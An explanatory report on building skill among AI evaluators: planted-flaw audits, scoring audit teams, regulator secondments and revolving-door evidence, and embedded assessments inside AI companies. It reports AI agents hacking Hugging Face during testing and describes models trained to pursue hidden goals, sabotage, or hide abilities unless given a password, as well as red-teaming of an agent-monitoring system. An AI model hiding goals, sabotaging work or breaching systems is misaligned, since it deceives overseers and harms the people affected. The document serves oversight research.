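AI researchers can make their own spiked samples by training a model to have a flaw and asking auditors to find it. For Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, even where the model believed the scoring was mistaken. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it believed reward models scored those recipes higher.

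Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them had the model's internal weights and its training data, and all three found the goal, one in about 90 minutes. They searched the training data, tried to get the model to reveal the goal, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into more understandable parts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it didn't find the goal. This suggests that access mattered a great deal, but only one team had such limited access, so nobody can tell how much of its failure was due to the team itself.

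A planted flaw is also reusable. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same challenge to an AI auditor. An evaluation body could give the same flawed model to each new group of recruits, as long as nobody told them the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides many more. Its 56 public models each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly. A regulator with a few capable computers could practise on them without asking an AI company for anything. It would need new models for a formal examination, since anyone can look up what is wrong with the published ones.

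In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers tested the company's pre-release model audit by planting flaws for it to find. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and added two normal models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent caught all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms. The agent alone found only one, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026).

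Worryingly, the automated check missed two models that weren't trying to conceal what they did. But three saboteurs are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely. By Wilson's formula, finding all three is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 100%.

### Scoring an audit team

Suppose an organiser gives two teams the same 20 models, of which 10 have a planted flaw and 10 are clean, without telling them how many are flawed. A team gets a hit when it flags a flawed model and correctly describes the flaw, and a false alarm when it flags a clean model. In this simplified example, neither team flags a flawed model for the wrong reason.

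| | Jumpy team | Cautious team |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.28 |

Counting hits alone would make the jumpy team look much better, but a team could get 10 out of 10 by flagging everything. The last row uses a measure from psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to raise the alarm:

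d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the jumpy team this is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37 before rounding. Someone who guesses scores zero. The two teams are almost equally good at telling flawed models from clean ones, and differ mainly in how much suspicion they need before they speak up.

Which team is better for a regulator depends on how common flaws are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If only 50 of 1,000 models had such a flaw, the jumpy team would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 285 clean models, while the cautious team would catch 25 and wrongly flag 95. The jumpy team would catch 15 more flawed models but raise 190 more false alarms, so it would be the better choice only if missing a flaw were at least 13 times as harmful as a false alarm. This could easily be true if a false alarm leads to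 a week of further testing and a miss puts a dangerous model on the market. The OPCW's strict rule, under which both teams would fail, makes more sense when a false alarm could start an international crisis.

Twenty models are enough to show that the jumpy team isn't guessing. If it had flagged 11 models at random, it would have had only a 3.5% chance of including eight or more of the flawed ones. But its true hit rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If it took a course and then scored nine hits and two false alarms on a similar set, the improvement could easily be luck. An organiser who wants to measure improvement will need more test items, and transcripts with planted faults are much cheaper to produce than whole models.

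### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to tests with planted flaws is that a team might get good at finding those flaws and still miss natural ones. A researcher who plants a flaw usually trains the model directly on one clear behaviour. A natural flaw might develop gradually from millions of training examples, take several forms, and have no name yet. Sheshadri and colleagues found some support for this concern. The way a flaw was planted greatly affected how easily their AI auditor could find it, and flaws planted by training on invented documents were easier to find than those planted by training on examples of the behaviour. If two artificial methods can differ that much, a team's score on either could be a poor guide to how it would do on a natural flaw.

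Even so, failing such a test is more informative than passing it. A team that can't find unconcealed sabotage probably won't find subtle sabotage. The OPCW's samples are artificial too, and a laboratory that can't identify a chemical in spiked soil shouldn't be analysing soil from a real attack. A pass should count for very little if the team has practised on flaws planted in the same way. Organisers can reduce this problem by varying how they plant flaws and reserving at least one method that no team has seen.

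They can also use natural flaws that somebody has already found. For example, AISI could give new recruits the transcripts from its July 2026 incident without saying which ones were bad. Singapore's first maths run from 2024 would also make a good exercise. A trainee would get the logs and the score of 89.9%, and have to work out why the score was too low.

To test elicitation, the organiser could train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then measure how much of that ability each team can bring out without the password. A fourth joint exercise could combine all of these. Each institute would first work alone on the same sealed set and submit its verdicts. The institutes would then compare notes and debug together, as the three teams did in 2024. A year later, they could repeat the exercise with a new set of similar difficulty to find out whether any of them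 had improved.

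## Secondments and hiring from industry

In a joint exercise, evaluators mostly stay in their own offices and compare logs. A secondment places an evaluator in another organisation for months, with a better chance of picking up unwritten knowledge, as did some of the laser builders Harry Collins studied. But if the host is an AI company, the regulator also has to consider whose interests the person will serve.

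### Who learns and who keeps the skill

| Who moves | What they can learn | Who has the skill afterwards | What may strain their loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator's employee, to a company | How the developer prompts and tests its own models | The regulator, if the person comes back | Judging former colleagues' work, or wanting a job there |
| A company's employee, to a regulator | How government reaches decisions, and how rivals' models behave | The company, apart from what the regulator's staff picked up | Judging their employer's products, or seeing its rivals' secrets |
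| A public body's employee, to another public body | The other team's methods and habits | Both bodies, if the visitor teaches as well as learns | Secrecy rules and national interests |

Borrowing an expert from a company is the fastest way for a regulator to bring in skill, but the regulator can easily lose that skill when the expert leaves. If someone seconded from a developer runs hacking tests alone for a year, the regulator gets a year of good tests and then has to find a replacement. Two newcomers who work beside the expert throughout may be able to run the tests afterwards.

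Seconding staff to a developer is slower than hiring from industry. Staff who join a developer's testing team will probably have to sign confidentiality agreements, so they can't tell their colleagues everything when they return. They can still bring back general habits, such as repairing the tools before each long run. They would be in an awkward position if they also had to assess the developer, because they would be judging the people they relied on to teach them.

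### The SEC's accounting fellowships

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has borrowed accountants through a fellowship programme since 1972, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2019). Fellows join the office of its chief accountant for two years. Accounting Today's *SEC Chief Accountant Adds Three Accounting Fellows* describes one intake of three fellows, who had been senior managers at the accounting firms BDO Seidman, Grant Thornton and PricewaterhouseCoopers.

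The SEC's *Professional Accounting Fellowship Program* (2022) explains how the agency chooses its fellows. Applicants send two letters of recommendation and an essay of eight to ten single-spaced pages that discusses a current problem in accounting, auditing or company reporting and recommends how to address it. The best applicants then spend a day at the SEC. They have several interviews of about 25 minutes, present the essay in five minutes and answer questions on it for another 15 minutes. Finally, staff question them for about an hour on a wide range of policy matters. An AI institute could adapt the essay and its defence by asking applicants to write up a verdict on a set of transcripts and then answer objections.

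Fellows have the same responsibilities as permanent staff. They may advise on how companies should apply accounting standards in unusual cases, help write rules, or oversee the bodies that set standards. Practical experience helps because someone who has recently audited a large company knows where its accountants will find room for interpretation.

To limit conflicts of interest, the SEC requires fellows to resign from their jobs before they start and to stay out of all matters related to their former employer. The programme is therefore closer to a fixed-term job than to a secondment. Fellows may still hope to return to their old employer or join one of its competitors.

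The SEC's guidance for applicants doesn't promise a job afterwards or set special rules for returning to industry. Former senior SEC officials are banned for one year from appearing before the agency in person for clients, but *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the American watchdog group POGO, notes that they may still be able to advise them behind the scenes. The SEC has also taken academics for one-year terms, and Accounting Today's *SEC Office of the Chief Accountant Names Academic Accounting Fellows* (2004) mentions one who was about to return to her university. Returning to a university creates less of a conflict of interest than returning to an audit firm, so academics on leave may also be a good source of AI evaluators.

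The programme has lasted a long time, which suggests that the SEC and the accounting profession both find it useful. But this is evidence of satisfaction, the lowest of Kirkpatrick's levels. Neither the guidance nor the notices include any measure of whether permanent staff learn from the fellows or make better decisions with their help.

America's audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), launched a similar two-year fellowship in March 2026. It is meant to bring in auditors with recent experience to share their knowledge with the staff (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Launches Audit Practitioner Fellowship Program*). The salary range in Washington is $164,800 to $258,280, although few people start near the top.

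### People who have moved in AI

AI evaluators don't yet have an equivalent with fifty years of history, and the moves that made news in 2026 were mostly appointments and resignations. In April the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead its AI testing centre, CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still joining and chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had been an Energy Department official, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. He resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director.

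Burns had inside knowledge of two leading companies but left before he could teach the centre's staff much. Outside government, an Anthropic employee moved to METR around September. As far as is known, nobody has measured whether any of these moves made an organisation better at testing models.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes a more limited kind of lending. AI companies would provide technical staff to help build testing tools that every evaluator can use, while separate institutions carried out the evaluations. The borrowed engineers could pass on much of their skill without evaluating their employer's model. But they would probably teach less about judgement, because people mostly learn it by arguing over real results.

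National institutes could combine staff exchanges with proficiency tests, as the chemical weapons laboratories do. If AISI and its Australian partner swapped two people for six months, each visitor could take a test before leaving and another after returning, looking for faults planted in transcripts. A few colleagues who stayed behind could take the same tests, to show how much people would have improved without the exchange.

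### Whether the hope of a job makes people softer

Researchers call the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they oversee the "revolving door". Most of their studies measure how the prospect of a future job affects what people do at work, not how much people learn from a posting.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. If these lawyers had been courting their next employers, one might expect them to have gone easy on the companies they prosecuted. The study looked for this in the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

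SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won higher damages in cases with damages, but their results were otherwise similar to their colleagues'. Those who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount of such work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages, and the likelihood of each of the other two outcomes was roughly 7% higher. Some lawyers in the data had come to the SEC from private firms, and their results were no different from other lawyers'.

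This is somewhat reassuring about hiring from industry, but deHaan and colleagues could study only cases the SEC had already decided to bring, so they would have missed a lawyer who did a favour by never filing charges. They also found weaker enforcement on some measures among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

Patent examiners, by contrast, granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to a firm that later hired them. If an examiner would normally have approved 60 of a firm's 100 applications, that means about 68 to 71. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found this in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* by linking over a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms those examiners later joined. These are mostly law firms that file patents for inventors, and they pay far more than the patent office.

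The patents those firms got from examiners they later hired received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests lower quality and makes it unlikely that the firms simply filed better applications. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners had little chance to pick the easy ones. Grant rates were also 6% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postcode as the eventual employer, and the favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners seem to have been lenient towards places where they might like to work, which could happen without any corrupt bargain.

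Credit analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show both effects. *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, a 2016 paper by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, compared analysts' ratings with those of benchmark rating agencies to distinguish an analyst's generosity from real improvement in a company. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of the other companies they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the inflation at about 10% of a standard deviation, which is small.

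*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. The hope of such a job also seemed to make analysts work harder, since their accuracy rose when banks were hiring more. Yet an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deals was more likely to get a job at that bank. In the same data, analysts' ratings of their future employers got worse during their last year at Moody's, according to ProMarket.

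*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied American financial firms that hired former regulators, using executives' job histories from 2001 to 2015. In the quarter after a hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Firms also borrowed less. This fits the idea that they hired former regulators for their skill in managing risk. The study found little sign of lighter penalties in the two years before or after the hire, though it could count only penalties that regulators made public.

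### Why skill and favouritism can both increase

Differences in what the next employer gains may help explain why the results differ. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC wants someone who knows how the SEC wins cases, and a tough record in court shows that knowledge. A firm that files patent applications benefits directly from each patent an examiner grants it. Patent examiners also get less scrutiny, because their supervisors are too busy to check most decisions closely.

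AI evaluation resembles both jobs. A developer that wants its own tests to work has good reason to hire people who find faults in everyone's models. But it also benefits when its own models are evaluated favourably, and an evaluator could help it by stopping a test early or setting a low token limit. Probably nobody would notice unless someone reread the transcripts.

Suppose an evaluator tests the models of n developers equally often, and hopes to work for one of them. This makes her find g percentage points more of the faults at the other developers, but l points fewer at the one she wants to join. The average change is

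((n − 1)g − l) / n.

With g at 10, l at 20 and ten developers, she finds 7 points more faults overall. With three developers, the gain disappears. These numbers are invented, but there are few frontier developers, so favouring one of them affects much more of an AI evaluator's work than favouring one of many law firms affects a patent examiner's. Even when she finds more faults overall, the ones she misses are concentrated in one company's models.

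### Recusal, disclosure and waiting periods

Recusal means staying out of decisions in which one has an interest, as SEC fellows do for their old firms. A regulator that oversees many companies loses little by it. But a six-person evaluation team with two people from each of three developers would lose a third of its members in every test, and perhaps its only biologist. The recused members could still teach general methods, as long as somebody else judged their former employer's model.

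Disclosure is less burdensome and lets outsiders look for bias. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American rating agencies have had to disclose when an analyst joins a company the analyst helped to rate, and to review the analyst's earlier work. These disclosures help researchers find out whether ratings were inflated before the move. But they don't prevent the inflation, and a long list of ties may make the public trust everyone less without showing whose work is unsound.

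A cooling-off period makes people wait before they take certain jobs. The best-known example in banking comes from a 2004 law, which American bank regulators put into practice with *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (Federal Register, 2005). For one year after leaving the regulator, a senior examiner may not accept pay from a bank he or she examined. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners* (2021) covers examiners who had continuing, broad and lead responsibility for the bank for at least two of the last twelve months and spent more than 70% of their working time on it. An examiner who breaks the rule can be fined up to $250,000, banned from the industry for up to five years, or both.

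The Federal Reserve took a long time to settle whom the rule should cover. It extended the restriction to more of its examiners in 2016 (Federal Reserve, 2016). Four years later, its inspector general still wanted a clearer definition of "senior examiner" (Federal Reserve OIG, *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners*, 2020).

Copying this rule for AI evaluators would achieve very little. A standard evaluation at AISI takes one or two weeks, so someone who tests a different company's model each time would never spend 70% of two months on one developer. A rule that covered every developer whose model she had tested would apply to her, but might leave her with almost nowhere to work in her field.

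That could be expensive for the regulator as well. Suppose an evaluator earns £100,000 in government for two years and could then earn £250,000 at a developer. If she must first wait a year in another job at her old salary, the rule costs her £150,000, equivalent to a £75,000 pay cut in each of her two years in government. Many candidates would go straight to the developer. deHaan and colleagues expect that if the SEC closed the revolving door, it would have to pay more or struggle to attract the best lawyers. Even Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found the clearest favouritism, warn that restrictions might keep talented people away and remove a reason to work hard. Kempf thinks a ban limited to companies that analysts have recently rated would do less damage than a broad one. Such a ban would not have stopped patent examiners from being lenient towards neighbouring firms that never hired them.

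The Federal Reserve has another safeguard that would suit AI evaluation better. When an examiner joins a bank they examined in the previous year, independent staff must review the examiner's working papers on that bank, normally within 60 days. They check that the examiner followed procedures and didn't soften any findings in the hope of a job. An AI institute could have someone reread the transcripts from a departing evaluator's last year, and compare the time and tokens she gave her new employer's model with what she gave the others. This wouldn't delay anyone's career, and would give the institute a second look at its own work. But it would come too late to stop a release, so spot checks during the year would still be worthwhile.

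### The 2026 disputes over trusted evaluators

In September 2026, METR faced the kind of suspicion these safeguards are meant to settle, after it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing testing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers.

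Critics also objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. An evaluator who expects catastrophe will tend to raise false alarms, whereas one who favours a company will tend to miss faults. Evaluators can recuse themselves over a former employer or a spouse's position, but recusing everyone who worries about AI would be impractical because such people are especially likely to choose this work.

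Tests with planted faults would help with this second complaint, because they measure false alarms as well as misses. They are less useful against favouritism, since an evaluator could do well on the test and still go easy on a friend. To catch that, a second team should check a sample of the transcripts. Elon Musk suggested instead that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the skill, but they would also have an interest in finding fault with a rival, and might learn its secrets.

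The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a problem with its independence from politicians. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes an October report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber officials. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. So a move between two public bodies can strain loyalties too.

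In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay 50 people $200,000 each, near the middle of the PCAOB's pay range for fellows, and leave nothing for computing.

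Moving senior staff closer to the president might well get the centre's warnings heard sooner. But as long as its reports stay unpublished, outsiders can't check whether its verdicts have changed since the move, and other evaluators can't learn from its methods.

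## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI company, where they use its systems, talk to its staff and read its documents. Unlike officials on secondment, who help with the company's own work, these evaluators are there to judge the company, and they answer to their own organisation. Nobody had done this at a frontier AI company before March 2026. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both hosted such evaluators and agreed to host more.

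As far as is known, all of these evaluators came from outside government, and most were already skilled. The placements gave them much better access than evaluators used to get, but nobody set the placements up as training.

### From three weeks to four months

In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found weaknesses in it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The paper, written mostly by people at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, is a guide to designing more such assessments.

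In July, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in outsiders to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another independent group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 in free credits for running models. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and their remit excluded the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

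In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic acted first, announcing such access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), which also names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

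On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will examine how a model behaved during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The table lists the placements with the clearest published terms.

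| Placement | Time on site | Access | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One METR researcher at Anthropic, March | Three weeks | Internal systems, to test part of the monitoring | Anthropic could redact sensitive details |
| Two people from METR and one from Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Six days in three visits | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, staff who answered questions | No payment; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
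| Six METR staff at Anthropic, from October | Ongoing | Like an employee's | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say so |
| Six Apollo staff at OpenAI, announced in November | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce staff at OpenAI, from early December | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions |

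The March placement came to about 15 working days, and the three investigators at OpenAI worked a total of 18 days. If Apollo's six people work at OpenAI full-time, they will work a total of about 520 days, nearly 16 times as many as in those two placements combined.

### Four companies in one report

METR also developed a way to assess several companies at once, mostly from outside. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of testing a single model before its release. METR first tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

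METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR evaluated four AI companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve the report.

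Any company could drop out without METR disclosing it, as long as the company hadn't yet approved the use of its information. Readers who see four companies named therefore can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and mattered little to the conclusions, and it objected only to the more serious redactions.

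A regulator could copy the process fairly easily, and putting the same questions to four companies would teach its staff what normal answers look like. It should be more careful about copying METR's tact. METR can't compel a company to take part, so it has to remain acceptable to the companies it evaluates. A newcomer trained by such an evaluator might also learn to stop asking when a company seemed annoyed, even if she worked for a regulator that could insist on an answer.

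### What people can learn inside

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, with remote access to the model for ten business days. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one Anthropic employee. This gave METR plenty of information about the model, but almost everything it knew about the model's surroundings came from what Anthropic chose to say. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. A company may also use a model internally long before outsiders test it.

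Charnock and colleagues divide an embedded evaluator's access into infrastructure, staff and documents. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what each kind of access adds to a test run from outside the company.

| Access to | Examples | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Monitoring systems, sandboxes, training environments, internal models | Whether the controls in the company's description are the ones actually running |
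| Staff | Interviews, demonstrations, meetings, message channels | Assumptions and worries that nobody has written down |
| Documents | Test results, agents' logs, incident reports | Faults the company already knows about, and how it dealt with them |

Outsiders often have trouble finding out how a system is configured. In April 2026, the UK's AISI couldn't properly test whether OpenAI's final set of safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A developer can build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test. But the developer constantly changes the real systems, and Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders may struggle to verify that the copy still matches them.

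Suppose Ruth, the experienced evaluator from earlier, works inside a developer. A company document says that agents get five million tokens for each hacking test. She checks the settings and finds that half the recent runs had only two million. The engineer who runs the tests tells her that his team lowered the limit in spring, when computing power was scarce, and forgot to raise it again. Ruth asks which of the company's published scores came from the runs with the lower limit. From outside, she would have had only the document and no reason to ask.

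The engineer didn't mention the token limit because he didn't think it was important, not because he was hiding anything. Charnock and colleagues list how a company's engineers improve agents' performance among the tacit knowledge that evaluators might pick up. Improving that performance is largely a matter of elicitation.

Working on site also helps evaluators work out what to ask next. The investigators at OpenAI returned a second time partly because their first draft had raised questions about how the company assembled its datasets. They had also noticed that the data was incomplete, and on the third visit they got a fuller set of transcripts. On that visit they also learned that a word used repeatedly in the agents' messages, which they had thought referred to a phase of a project, was an agent's name. Three skilled people had misread a basic fact for over two weeks, so a beginner on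 a short visit would probably leave with several such mistakes uncorrected.

Even on site, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too many transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

### The dispute over OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's November announcement disappointed many AI safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says the assessors' access is very narrow and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

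Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI picked credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily. He also thinks the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and the published terms support him on that point.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, says they get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a September document in which she explained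 the reasoning. Under this approach, a developer makes specific, testable claims about a model's safety, and each assessor checks the claims that match its expertise. If Transluce is checking OpenAI's alignment tests, it makes some sense to give it access to those tests and not to the whole company.

Limiting assessors to a short list of approved employees works well when they know in advance what they need. But assessors go inside a company largely to find problems nobody thought to look for. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation with an employee has a 5% chance of revealing one. The chance of finding at least one is then 40% after 10 conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 95% after 60. In practice, the chance per conversation may be higher or lower with approved employees, who may be better informed than the rest or better at giving the company's official account. Still, a short list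 can make it much less likely that assessors hear about a problem by accident.

Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Companies will probably refuse less often if they expect their refusals to be published.

The other complaint is about who controls what the public sees. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule is defensible because an employee can be wrong about another team's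 work, but it might also keep a true remark from the public if no records support it.

Anthropic's terms have become looser over the same period. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although the company removed nothing. For its later assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

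In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. So an evaluator can publicly disagree with its host company under these terms, but readers can't check much of the evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. In October, METR sent six people to Anthropic. This partly answers the criticism about staffing but not the one about authority, because Anthropic could still ask them to leave.

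### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Between the September pledges and the November agreements, evaluators and academics described what they thought a credible arrangement required. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. The table compares the document's five conditions with the terms Transluce accepted two months later.

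| Condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control what they write and take no payment that depends on their findings | No payment, and editorial control subject to redactions, but OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends |
| Companies host several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints | OpenAI chose four, with different subjects |
| Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak freely to the company's board | Transluce can publish its terms but no results on internal-only models; a board committee gets the full report |
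| Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings | Transluce can take disputes to executives and the board committee; it lists no protection against lawsuits |
| Access matches that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments | Selected models, tests and documents, with more at OpenAI's discretion |

The largest gap is in access. Transluce presumably decided that six weeks of limited access was better than none, which seems reasonable for a pilot. It intends to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, but that isn't certain because the two sides haven't finalised the details.

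The five conditions are meant to make the findings credible. None of them concerns training, so a placement could meet all five without teaching new evaluators the job.

### Time, cost and trade secrets

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. A developer keeps changing its models and controls, so evaluators who leave after six weeks can't see whether it fixed the faults they found. Evaluators already inside can also start investigating an incident immediately, without first negotiating a contract and learning how the systems fit together. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular reviews, which can run longer if evaluators find something, and extra reviews after serious incidents.

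This takes a lot of staff time on both sides. The developer has to vet the evaluators, give them computers and workspace, and make engineers and lawyers available. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company does much of this for any new employee. They expect the benefits to far outweigh the costs, and note that the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI, caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Preventing one such incident could justify many visits. But nobody yet knows how many incidents these assessments prevent, and the direct evidence so far comes from short pilots.

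Evaluation organisations probably bear a heavier burden for their size, because someone who spends four months inside one company isn't testing another company's new model or doing research. Charnock and colleagues hope that demand for embedded assessments will gradually increase the number of qualified evaluators, but that is likely only if someone trains them.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. Evaluators inside a company may overhear secrets unrelated to their assessment, and they will still know them after they leave. Charnock and colleagues collect safeguards from other fields. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, lawyers for one side read the other's source code on secured computers, without taking copies away. An AI company could similarly keep evaluators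 away from unrelated teams, log what they open and screen their notes.

Embedded evaluators could also be required to wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an embedded evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than one of the company's own engineers, who may be free to move there directly. They also think working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the company doesn't have to send passwords and sensitive data over the internet.

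These safeguards make it harder to use a placement as training. The regulator will count it as a success if an official learns how a company's engineers get the best out of an agent, but the company may consider that a leak. They would have to agree beforehand which lessons she could bring back to the regulator.

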